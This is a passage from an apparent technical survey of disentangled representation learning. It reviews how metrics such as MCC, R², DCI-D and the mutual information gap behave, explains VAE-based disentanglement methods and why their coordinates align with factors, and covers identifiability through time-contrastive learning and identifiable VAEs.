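The choice of probe can change which model scores higher. Eastwood and Williams trained four models on pictures of a teapot that varied in five factors. With a linear probe, an ordinary variational autoencoder had a DCI-D of 0.67 and the β-VAE, a variant designed for disentanglement, had 0.66. With random forests, the ordinary autoencoder had 0.86 and the β-VAE had 0.90.

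The mutual information gap doesn't require a probe. Mutual information measures how many bits of information a code carries about a factor. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes the gap for each factor as the difference between the two highest mutual information values among the codes. Researchers usually divide this difference by the factor's entropy, so that the maximum is 1, and average the results over the factors. Invertible coordinate-wise changes to the codes don't affect the gap, because they preserve each code's mutual information with each factor.

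Suppose squares are red or blue and large or small, each half the time, and that one code records colour and another records size. If colour and size are independent, the colour code gives one bit of information about colour and the size code gives none, so the gap is 1. If instead nine in ten large squares are red and nine in ten small ones are blue, the size code gives 0.53 bits about colour and the gap drops to 0.47, although the encoder hasn't changed.

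The table gives the other scores for three encoders when z₁ and z₂ are independent, using a linear probe for R² and DCI-D.

| Codes | MCC | MCC by ranks | R² | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2z₁, −z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁³, z₂³ | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2z₁ + z₂, z₁ + 2z₂ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 |

### Testing the scores on constructed encoders

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, implemented seven scores, trained more than 14,000 models, and found that the scores sometimes gave conflicting results about what was disentangled. When scores conflict, it is hard to tell which one is wrong, because nobody knows exactly what a trained encoder has learned.

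Joshi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by not training anything. They drew factors at random and computed the codes from them with a chosen formula, so they knew in advance what a correct score would be. Most of their experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples, and averaged over five random seeds. They focused on MCC, R² and DCI-D. They had reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, published between 2020 and 2025, and found MCC in 25, R² in nine, DCI in two and the mutual information gap in none.

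They classified the test cases by how the factors depend on one another and by what the encoder does to them. The electrical circuit described earlier illustrates both. Its temperature T and current I are independent if separate sources set them, and correlated if a thermostat links them. Its resistance R depends only on T, and its voltage V depends on two other factors.

An encoder may rescale the factors, as in (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V), transform each one nonlinearly, or mix them linearly. It may also return too few codes, such as (T, I), or too many. Extra codes can be copies or mixtures of the factors, or the encoder can spread one factor over several codes. For example, V might equal √(a₁² + a₂²), where neither a₁ nor a₂ alone predicts V. As a control, one encoder returns random numbers.

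Joshi and colleagues then tested four properties that a trustworthy score should have:

- it does not change when only the correlation between the factors changes;
- it is 1 when the encoder keeps every freely varying factor, and lower when it loses one;
- it does not change when the encoder adds codes without changing what it identifies;
- it is close to 0 for random codes.

None of the scores had all four.

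**Correlation between factors.** If z₁ and z₂ have correlation ρ, the MCC of our entangled pair is (2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ), a special case of a formula that Joshi and colleagues derive for symmetric mixtures. With the same encoder, MCC is 0.894 at ρ = 0 and 2.9/√8.6 ≈ 0.989 at ρ = 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, the factors become nearly the same variable, so any mixture of them correlates strongly with both. MCC is lowest at ρ = −0.5, where it is 0.866, and rises towards 1 again as ρ approaches −1. In the simulations, entangled encoders reached an MCC of 0.97.

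R² remains 1 at every correlation short of ±1, because the same linear formulas still recover the factors. DCI-D separated mixed codes from unmixed ones better than MCC did, but with ten factors it was close to zero even for moderate mixing. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative, which seems fair if the aim was only linear recovery. If the aim was disentanglement, a low score is correct, but it barely distinguishes an encoder that moderately mixes the factors from one that has learned nothing.

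One remedy is to score the encoder on different data from its training data. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) trains its models on correlated factors but scores them on samples in which the factors are uncorrelated. This removes the inflation if someone can produce the rare combinations of factors, but it doesn't make MCC strict, since our entangled pair still scores 0.89.

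If an encoder keeps one of ten independent factors and discards the other nine, MCC is 1 because it averages only over matched pairs. R² is about 0.1, which correctly reflects the loss, because the probe has to predict all ten factors.

Joshi and colleagues are less clear about DCI-D. They prove that it tends to 1 with unlimited samples, and in their summary they report perfect disentanglement with nine of ten factors lost. But when they describe the simulation, they say that DCI-D declines steadily as factors disappear. The scaling of the importances could explain the difference. If all the importances for a lost factor are zero, the factor drops out of the average and the score is 1. If the importances for each factor must add up to one, as in the definition of Eastwood and colleagues, the only remaining code has an importance of one for all ten factors, and the score is 0. Papers that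 report DCI-D should therefore state how the importances were scaled and also report informativeness, which falls when factors are lost.

An encoder can omit a factor without losing information if the factors it keeps determine the omitted one. When the omitted factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI-D correctly stayed near 1. When it depended on two others, as voltage V = IR depends on current I and resistance R, both scores fell even though no information was lost. Scores that compare variables in pairs are unlikely to detect this kind of dependence. For example, if I and R are independent with mean zero, V is uncorrelated with each of them. MCC was 1 in all these cases, so it couldn't distinguish a harmless omission from a harmful one.

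MCC and DCI-D can both mislead when there are more codes than factors. An angle can be recovered from its sine and cosine together but not from either alone, and MCC can match it to only one of them. For codes that spread each factor in this way, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though every factor remained recoverable. DCI-D correctly stayed near 1 for these codes. But when all the codes were linear mixtures of the factors, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the extra codes were just as mixed as the others.

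R² collapsed when the encoder distorted the factors nonlinearly and added extra codes that were nonlinear mixtures of them. The paper's detailed results contradict its overview, which lists R² as robust to extra codes. All the scores remained stable only when the extra codes were rescaled copies of single factors.

Random codes can get a high MCC when there are few samples per code. With n samples, two unrelated variables typically have a correlation of size 1/√n by chance. MCC uses the best match among m codes, so it selects the largest of these chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues estimate that the resulting MCC is at least √(2 log m / n). They observed an MCC of 0.83 with one random code for every two samples, and about 0.95 with as many codes as samples. R² stayed near zero because they tested the probe on held-out samples. DCI-D was moderately inflated when samples were scarce.

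Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable once the ratio of codes to samples, m/n, exceeds about 0.1, and warn that studies of language models often go far beyond this, with 4,096 codes and a few hundred samples. Their formula for the MCC expected by chance suggests a milder problem. It depends only on the logarithm of m, so m/n is a poor guide for wide networks. The formula gives 0.48 for ten codes and twenty samples, but only 0.20 for 4,096 codes and 400 samples, where m/n is above ten. The approximation behind it is also much better at 400 samples than at twenty. Chance matches could therefore make a weak result look moderate, but they could hardly produce an MCC of 0.9. Joshi and colleagues also recommend calculating every score for random codes, with the numbers of codes, factors and samples unchanged, which is a safer check than any threshold.

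R² is therefore the safest of these scores when factors are correlated or samples are few, but it can't show that factors have been separated. Joshi and colleagues regard all three main scores as reliable when the factors are independent and each has one code. They constructed their encoders instead of training them, so their results show that the failures can happen, but not how often they happen with trained encoders. They also left out factors that take only a few distinct values.

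### When nobody knows the true factors

None of these scores can be calculated directly for a trained language model, because nobody has a list of the factors behind its text. Researchers can instead choose some concepts and test for those. For each known concept, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) selects the feature whose activity correlates with it most on a training set, then averages the correlations of the selected features on a test set in which the concepts vary independently. The separate test set also keeps chance matches from inflating the score, since a feature selected by accident will on average be uncorrelated with the concept in new data.

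A high score on such a test means that single features track the chosen concepts. It doesn't show what the other features represent, or whether the model itself divides up its input in this way. A low score is also ambiguous. In the circuit, a feature that tracks voltage is a correct discovery, but it would not count toward the score if the researcher had listed only temperature and current.

Researchers can also compare a model's codes with those from a second training run instead of with the true factors. This tests what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, and the score has to be unaffected by the changes that the theory permits, but not by others. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, take from identifiability theory the principle that a similarity measure should be unaffected by any transformation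 that leaves the model's distribution unchanged. If one run returns (z₁, z₂) and another returns (2z₁ + z₂, z₁ + 2z₂), their R² is 1 and their MCC is 0.89. If the network's representation is fixed only up to linear mixing, these runs agree completely, and the lower MCC is not evidence that identification failed.

Runs can agree and still be wrong. Two runs that both return 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ have an MCC of 1 with each other, but each has an MCC of 0.89 with the true factors. Disagreement is more conclusive, because if two runs differ by more than reordering and rescaling, at least one of them has failed to recover the true factors up to reordering and rescaling. We can know this without seeing the factors, but we can't tell which run failed. Locatello and colleagues had this problem when choosing among their trained models, and found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled ones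 without labels.

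## Disentangling through the training objective of an autoencoder

The models in that study were all variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). Their designers added penalties to the VAE's training objective, hoping to separate the factors without labels.

### The variational autoencoder

A VAE combines a prior, a decoder and an encoder. The prior p(z) is the assumed distribution of the latent variables, usually independent standard Gaussians. The decoder p(x|z) turns a latent vector into a distribution over pictures. The encoder q(z|x) turns a picture into a distribution over latent vectors. For each coordinate j, it outputs a mean μⱼ(x) and a variance σⱼ²(x), and that coordinate of the code is drawn from the Gaussian with this mean and variance, independently of the other coordinates.

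Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log probability that the model gives to the data. This requires averaging over every latent vector that might have produced x, which is intractable for a deep decoder. A VAE therefore maximises a lower bound on it:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q(z|x).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the picture from its noisy code. The second subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only if they are the same. For Gaussians it equals

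½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture incurs no penalty but carries no information. A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and reducing σ to 0.01 adds another 2.3. Training therefore makes a coordinate precise only if the precision improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the added penalty. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means μ(x) as the representation.

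### Three parts of one penalty

The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. To see why this might disentangle factors, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, averaged the KL term over the whole data set. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes that we get by picking a picture at random and encoding it. The average is then the sum of three parts:

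- the mutual information between pictures and codes;
- the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)), which measures how far the coordinates are from being independent of one another;
- a term for each coordinate, KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)), which measures how far its distribution is from the prior.

For example, two Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.9 have a total correlation of −½ log(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.83 nats, compared with zero for two independent ones.

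The β-VAE increases the weight on all three parts. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, point out that a larger β makes the coordinates more independent but also removes information about the picture from the code, so reconstructions get worse. If β is too large, the code no longer contains enough information to recover the factors.

Both papers proposed a heavier penalty on the total correlation only. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues multiplies the total correlation by β and leaves the other two parts unchanged. The two objectives are the same when β = 1 + γ, but the methods estimate the total correlation differently.

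The total correlation is difficult to estimate because q(z) mixes the encoder's output for every picture in the data set. FactorVAE shuffles each coordinate separately across a batch of codes, which destroys any dependence between coordinates. It then trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. If D(z) is the discriminator's probability that z is real, the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over real codes estimates the total correlation. The β-TCVAE instead estimates it from each batch with a weighted formula, which is biased but needs no second network.

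Kim and Mnih reported that FactorVAE disentangled better than the β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality. Chen and colleagues also found a better trade-off with their method, and saw no significant change when they removed the mutual information penalty. They concluded that the total correlation explains the β-VAE's success.

However, a low total correlation is not enough to show that the factors are disentangled. Kim and Mnih note that it is zero if the encoder ignores the picture and always outputs the prior. It can also be zero when the code keeps all the information but entangles the factors, as with rotated Gaussian factors.

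InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network whose generator receives a few code variables as well as random noise. An auxiliary network predicts the code variables from each generated picture. Training the generator to make these predictions more accurate raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the code variables and the picture.

The β-VAE penalises the mutual information between real pictures and their encodings. As Kim and Mnih explain, InfoGAN rewards a different quantity, the mutual information between sampled codes and the pictures generated from them. InfoGAN's reward doesn't determine the choice of axes either, because an invertible change to the code variables leaves their mutual information with the picture unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the β-TCVAE had a consistently higher mutual information gap than InfoGAN.

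### The experiment with more than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues (2019) tested whether such objectives reliably improve disentanglement. They compared six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. AnnealedVAE gradually lets more information through the code during training. DIP-VAE-I pushes the covariance matrix of the codes' means towards the identity, and DIP-VAE-II does the same for the noisy samples.

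Each of the six methods had six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which determine the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. With seven data sets, this makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models, all with the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates. One data set was dSprites, a collection of simple shapes that vary in position, size and rotation. Three others were harder versions of dSprites that gave the shapes random colours, a noisy background, or a background cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*. The remaining three were Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D.

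The researchers scored the models on six measures (the mutual information gap, DCI-D, BetaVAE, FactorVAE, Modularity and SAP). On average, the objective explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. The objective and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. Because of the seed, a model trained with a poor setting often scored higher than one trained with a good setting, and no method was consistently best. The researchers fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

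A user without labels would also need a way to find the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried to select models by reconstruction error, the KL term, the full objective and the total correlation. Some of these measures correlated with disentanglement in some cases, but there was no consistent pattern.

They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a labelled data set and using them on a different one. The table shows how often a model with the chosen setting matched or beat a randomly selected model, so a useless rule would score about 50 per cent. The second column of results comes from Locatello and colleagues' extended 2020 study, which added MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robotic arm.

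| Score and data set used to judge the result | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, same data set | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Different score, same data set | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Same score, different data set | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different score, different data set | 54.9% | 52.7% |

A good setting therefore helps with new seeds on the same data but carries over poorly to new data, where a user without labels would need it. Even a good setting doesn't show which of its 50 runs succeeded. Locatello (2021) reports in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that imprecise labels for 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the data were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven data sets.

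The experiment also showed that stronger penalties generally made the noisy codes less correlated, but often made the means, which people use in practice, more correlated. The main exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlation between the means.

Noise can hide correlation in this way. Suppose two means have variance 0.2 and correlation 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.8 to each. The noisy codes have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Their total correlation is about 0.02 nats, compared with 0.83 for the means. A total correlation penalty on the noisy codes would barely penalize the dependence between the means.

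The study also did not find that disentanglement reliably reduced the number of examples needed to learn a new task. The researchers divided each model's accuracy after 100 training examples by its accuracy after 10,000, and models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. But they caution that few of their models were well disentangled, and that they didn't test other possible benefits, such as interpretability.

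These results apply to convolutional networks and mostly synthetic pictures with a few independent factors. This setting favoured the methods, since their penalties assume independence, so the failures are hard to attribute to correlations between the true factors. A different architecture might have changed the results, however.

### Why the coordinates often line up

Although training was unreliable, many VAEs learned coordinates that matched single factors. The lower bound doesn't obviously favour such coordinates, because factor rotation changes neither the reconstruction nor the KL term if the encoder can output any Gaussian distribution.

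*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) uses the encoder's noise to explain why training favors some rotations of the latent space over others. In practice, the encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate, probably because this makes the calculation easier. After a rotation, the ideal noise would usually be correlated between coordinates. The encoder can't produce correlated noise, so the rotated solution does worse on the training objective.

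Column cⱼ of the decoder's Jacobian describes how the output changes when coordinate j of the code changes slightly. Adding small independent noise with standard deviation σⱼ to each coordinate adds an average squared error of Σⱼ σⱼ²‖cⱼ‖² to the reconstruction. Shrinking every σⱼ would reduce this error, but the KL term includes a penalty of −log σⱼ², which grows as σⱼ shrinks. With two coordinates, fixing the total penalty fixes the product σ₁σ₂ = k. The smallest possible error is then 2k‖c₁‖‖c₂‖, which occurs when both coordinates contribute equally to the error.

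Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that outputs 4z₁ + z₂, −3z₁ + z₂ and 5z₁ − z₂. The columns of its matrix have squared lengths 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the smallest error is 2k√150 ≈ 24.5k. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5. The smallest error rises to about 52.4k, even though both decoders reconstruct equally well without noise.

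Rotating the code changes the lengths of the two columns, but not the area of the parallelogram they span. The product of the lengths is at least this area, and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular. The noise therefore favours perpendicular columns. In the example, a rotation of about 5 degrees makes them perpendicular and lowers the error to 23.2k. For a linear decoder, the preferred directions are those of principal component analysis (PCA). For a nonlinear decoder, the same preference applies near each point.

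The proof assumes that each coordinate either has little noise or is pure noise that the decoder ignores. This is realistic for the models tested, since in every case the simplified KL term stayed within 3 per cent of the exact one for at least 90 per cent of training. But the theorem concerns a simplified problem, in which the noise levels and rotations can be optimised directly, so it doesn't guarantee that a network will reach the solution.

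Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by giving a β-VAE an encoder whose noise could be correlated between coordinates. The table gives a variant of the mutual information gap. The synthetic data come from points in a square, mapped linearly into three dimensions or nonlinearly into six.

| Model | dSprites | Linear synthetic data | Nonlinear synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, independent noise | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
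| β-VAE, correlated noise allowed | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The scores varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the ordinary β-VAE on dSprites. Part of this variation was consistent with the proposed mechanism, since runs whose decoders had columns closer to perpendicular tended to score higher.

The result also counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation. The KL term contains the total correlation whether or not the encoder's noise is independent, so both β-VAEs penalised it. Yet the one with correlated noise did little better on dSprites than an autoencoder without a penalty. Penalising the total correlation may help, but it can't account for the β-VAE's success on its own.

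### When the preferred directions are the true factors

Whether this preference helps depends on how the true factors affect the data. Suppose again that we observe only the left and right edges of a square, and that we train a linear VAE on them. We measure each variable as a deviation from its average.

Suppose a program picks the centre p and half-width r independently, which puts the edges at p − r and p + r. Moving the centre shifts both edges in the same direction, and changing the half-width shifts them in opposite directions, so the two effects are perpendicular. If the centre varies twice as much as the half-width, the VAE's training objective favours exactly these two factors. If they vary equally, every rotation of the factors keeps their effects perpendicular, and the objective does not favour centre and half-width over the two edges.

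Now suppose the program picks the left edge L and the full width w independently, with equal variance. The edges are L and L + w, so the effects of the two factors are no longer perpendicular. The VAE's best solution uses coordinates rotated by about 32 degrees, 0.85L + 0.53w and −0.53L + 0.85w. With unlimited data, this solution is the same in every run, up to order and sign, so it is statistically identifiable. It is still structurally wrong, because each coordinate mixes the two factors.

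Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, found that the standard data sets happen to suit the VAE, because the variance their factors produce lines up with the directions its objective favours. They then altered each picture slightly to disrupt this alignment without changing the factors. The leading VAE-based methods no longer produced disentangled representations, but a non-variational method performed the same. A high score on the original data sets is therefore weak evidence that a VAE will find the factors of a new data set.

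One can instead explicitly assume that the Jacobian of the true mixing function has perpendicular columns. Gresele and colleagues developed this idea in 2021 as independent mechanism analysis. If the assumption holds, the VAE's bias toward perpendicular columns at least pushes the decoder toward a property of the true mixing function.

### Newer penalties and discrete codes

Later work refines the total correlation penalty. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) combines FactorVAE's discriminator with InfoGAN's auxiliary network. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) repeatedly splits the total correlation into smaller parts. With four coordinates, for example, we can separate the dependence within (z₁, z₂) and within (z₃, z₄) from the dependence between the two pairs.

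Weighting these parts differently may change which solution training reaches, but it doesn't guarantee identifiability. The parts are nonnegative and sum to the total correlation. If entangled coordinates are independent, their total correlation is zero, so every part is zero and no choice of weights can penalise the entangled solution.

Other methods restrict the code to a finite set of values. A vector-quantised VAE replaces the encoder's output with the nearest vector in a learned codebook. Li and colleagues describe this as a limit on the format of the representation. The decoder receives only the codebook vector, so each selection from a codebook with 512 entries can carry at most nine bits. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) restricts each latent coordinate to one of K values and adds FactorVAE's total correlation penalty.

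The 2019 impossibility theorem doesn't cover discrete factors, but discrete codes can have the same problem. Suppose each picture shows a square or a circle, in red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely. One code could record colour and another shape. The second code could instead be 1 for a red square or a blue circle and 0 for the other two pictures. The two codes would still be independent and would together determine the picture, but changing the first while holding the second fixed would change both colour and shape.

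This ambiguity depends on the probabilities. If 30 per cent of the shapes are red and, independently, 40 per cent are squares, the second alternative code is no longer independent of colour. It takes the value "red square or blue circle" for 40 per cent of red shapes and 60 per cent of blue ones, so requiring independence can rule it out. This doesn't work on the standard benchmarks, because their factors are uniformly distributed.

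Diffusion models generate data by gradually removing noise. Like autoencoders, they aren't identifiable without further restrictions or richer data, according to Moran and Aragam.

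## Identification from time, labels and paired observations

Richer data can mean a video instead of separate pictures, pictures with labels, or two recordings of the same event. In each case we know something about how the observations are related. To fit the data, a false set of factors then has to reproduce both these relations and the distribution of single observations.

### Why a second context helps

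Suppose two independent Gaussian factors, s₁ and s₂, have mean zero. Both have variance 1 in daytime recordings, while in night-time recordings s₁ has variance 4 and s₂ has variance 1. If we rotate the axes by an angle θ, the new coordinates are s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ and s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ. Their covariance is (v₁ − v₂) sin θ cos θ, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of s₁ and s₂.

By day this covariance is zero at every angle, so the rotation cannot be detected, as in factor analysis. At night it is 3 sin θ cos θ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. A rotation of 45 degrees gives the new coordinates a correlation of 0.6, and even 10 degrees gives 0.25. Requiring the coordinates to be independent both by day and by night therefore fixes the axes up to order and sign, even though every distribution is Gaussian.

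The change has to affect the factors differently, as with the Gaussian clouds that separated a square's colour from its position. If both variances rose to 4 at night, every rotation would still be possible.

This calculation covers only linear mixing, but extra contexts also constrain nonlinear alternatives. The Darmois construction produces ranks that are independent in the context where we calculate them but usually dependent in other contexts. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain in their 2023 review that independence must hold in every segment of a changing series, which multiplies the number of constraints by the number of segments.

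### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into an algorithm for time series:

1. Cut the series into segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label every time point with the number of its segment.
3. Train a neural network to name the segment from the data at a single time point. The last hidden layer, h(x), has one unit per factor, and the output scores are weighted sums of these units.
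4. Discard the output layer and apply linear ICA to h(x).

The classifier has no information about the factors, but to name segments as accurately as possible it has to learn how their distributions differ. For segments of equal length, the ideal score for segment τ, relative to segment 1, is log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x), where p_τ is the density of the data in segment τ. If the factors are Gaussians with mean zero and variances vᵢ(τ), this difference equals

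½ Σᵢ (1/vᵢ(1) − 1/vᵢ(τ)) sᵢ² + a constant for each segment.

Each log density also contains a term for how the mixing function stretches or compresses space near x. This term can be complicated, but it cancels because the mixing function is the same in every segment, leaving a weighted sum of the squared factors. The network's score is a weighted sum of its hidden units, so each segment gives one linear equation between the hidden units and the squared factors.

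If s₁ and s₂ have variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) in three segments, the ideal scores are ⅜s₁² and ⅜s₂², each plus a constant. The hidden units must therefore equal s₁² and s₂² up to linear mixing and a shift. Linear ICA can undo the mixing because the squares are not Gaussian.

With n factors we need at least n + 1 segments, and no factor's changes across segments may be a weighted sum of the others' changes. If two factors have variances (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9) in three segments, every score depends only on s₁² + s₂². Adding more segments in which the two variances are equal doesn't help.

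The method also works when the segments change each factor's log density through another function, such as |s| for a Laplace distribution. It then recovers that function of each factor. A square or an absolute value loses the factor's sign, but Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs can be recovered in principle, because the points where a factor is zero divide the space of observations into two halves. They add that this step may be very difficult in practice.

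The final linear ICA also assumes that the factors' variances do not rise and fall together. If the variances of two factors do so, but not in exact proportion, the factors' squares are independent within each segment but correlated over the whole series, and linear ICA could return the wrong mixture.

Hyvärinen and Morioka tested time-contrastive learning on 20 simulated factors with Laplace distributions, whose scales changed from one 512-point segment to the next. An invertible neural network mixed the factors. Time-contrastive learning recovered them reasonably well, while linear ICA, a kernel method and a denoising autoencoder failed on the nonlinear mixtures. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with more layers in the mixing network.

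They also trained the method on recordings of magnetic brain activity from nine resting volunteers, made with 306 sensors and divided into 12.5-second segments. They then used the learned features to classify recordings in which the volunteers heard sounds, saw images, felt touches or received no stimulus. These features consistently gave higher accuracy than those from the other methods, and networks with three or more layers did better than a linear one. This shows that the features are useful, but nobody knows the true sources in the brain, so the test can't show that the method recovered them.

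In the brain experiment, a single classifier trained to distinguish the segments of all sessions mainly learned artificial differences between sessions. The researchers had to give each session its own output layer. This matters for other applications because a segment label carries information about anything that changes over time, including the position of a sensor.

### Permutation-contrastive learning

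Time-contrastive learning cannot tell the segments of a series apart if they all have the same distribution. But each value may still depend on the one before. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2017) uses this dependence in permutation-contrastive learning. The method trains a network to distinguish real pairs of consecutive observations, x(t) and x(t − 1), from pairs that match x(t) with an observation from a random time.

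The ideal classifier measures how much more likely two observations are as neighbours in time than as an unrelated pair. The stretching terms cancel again in this ratio, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per factor, which depends on that factor's values at the two times. With enough data, hidden units that fit this form recover the factors up to an invertible change of each one. The factors may have identical distributions, provided their dependence over time is strong enough and not too similar to that of a Gaussian series.

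A Gaussian example shows why the last condition is needed. Suppose two Gaussian factors have variance 1, and successive values have correlation ρ₁ in one factor and ρ₂ in the other. After a 45-degree rotation, the covariance between one new coordinate and the previous value of the other has magnitude |ρ₁ − ρ₂|/2. This is 0.2 for correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, so the rotation is detectable, but it is zero if both correlations are 0.9. If the factors' correlations agree at every time lag, the rotation is undetectable at every lag. Gaussian series therefore need different autocorrelations to be identifiable, but sufficiently non-Gaussian ones don't.

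The 2017 theorem excluded a class of series termed quasi-Gaussian, which is wider than the class of Gaussian series. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) corrected the definition of that class and proved identifiability under a more general condition.

### The identifiable variational autoencoder

A segment number is one example of an auxiliary variable, an extra observation u that changes the distribution of the factors. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) extended contrastive training to any auxiliary variable, such as a class label, the sound that accompanies an image, or the stimulus in a brain experiment. The network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled.

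Their general theorem requires 2n + 1 values of u that change the slopes and curvatures of the factors' log densities in sufficiently different ways. For 20 factors, that is 41 values. The simplest models, in which u changes each log density through a single function, can't satisfy this requirement. A separate theorem covers these models and again leaves a linear mixing for linear ICA to remove.

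Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, replaced the classifier with a variational autoencoder. An ordinary VAE has one fixed prior p(z). The identifiable VAE (iVAE) has a prior p(z|u) that depends on the auxiliary variable, and its encoder receives u as well as x. Training maximises the usual lower bound. The log prior of each factor has the form

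log p(zᵢ|u) = log Qᵢ(zᵢ) + Σⱼ λᵢⱼ(u) Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) − log Zᵢ(u), with j running from 1 to k.

Distributions of this form are called exponential families, and u affects the distribution only through the weights λ. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, k = 2 and the functions T are z and z². If the mean is fixed at zero and only the variance changes, k = 1 and the only function is z².

The theorem has five main conditions.

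| Condition | What it does | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| The factors are independent given u | excludes mixtures that are dependent for some value of u | mixtures of the factors can fit the data |
| The prior is an exponential family | makes differences in log density linear in the functions T | the proof has no linear equations to solve |
| There are nk + 1 values of u whose differences in λ form an invertible matrix | supplies as many independent equations as unknowns | the equations fix only some combinations of the functions T |
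| The mixing function is injective, so different factors give different noise-free data | makes it possible to work back from data to factors | no method can separate factor values that give the same data |
| The noise has a known distribution whose characteristic function (its Fourier transform) is almost never zero | lets us calculate the noise-free distribution from the noisy one | noise can hide the difference between two models |

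The functions T must also be differentiable, and none may be a weighted sum of the others. Under these conditions, any two models that give the same distribution of x for every u have functions T that differ only by an invertible linear mixing and a shift. The proof subtracts log densities, as in time-contrastive learning.

Further conditions remove the linear mixing, so that each learned coordinate depends on exactly one true factor. If k is at least 2, the functions T and the mixing function only need to be sufficiently smooth. If k = 1, each T must also be non-monotonic, like z².

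If the factors are Gaussian and the label u changes only their means, the factors still can't be distinguished from some linear mixtures of them. Suppose two independent factors have variance 1 in each of three contexts, with means (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). After a rotation of 45 degrees they are still independent Gaussians with variance 1, and their means are (0, 0), (√2, √2) and (−√2, √2). The model allows any means, so it can't exclude the rotation.

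#### How much variation is enough

Counting the values of u is a quick way to check how many factors the condition allows in a data set. With ten class labels that change both the mean and the variance of Gaussian factors, it allows at most four, since four factors need 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 labels and five need 11. If only the variances change, it allows up to nine factors with ten labels and one with a binary label.

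A continuous u doesn't guarantee enough variation, even though it has infinitely many values. Khemakhem and colleagues give an example that satisfies the condition, in which two factors have variances u and u². The condition would fail if the variances were u and 2u, because dividing the second factor by √2 would give the two factors equal variances for every u, and we couldn't then detect a rotation of them.

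These counts are sufficient but not always necessary. The theorem requires three contexts, but two were enough in the day and night example because the mixing was linear. The counts also don't determine how much data we need. If the variances change only from 1 to 1.01, the theorem still applies, but the difference would be very hard to detect in a finite sample.

#### Factors that remain dependent given the label

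The theorem allows the factors to be correlated overall, provided u explains the correlation. If large squares are often red only because both properties depend on a known category, size and colour are independent once we know the category. If size and colour stay dependent within each category, the theorem doesn't apply, and training can produce the wrong factors without any sign of an error.

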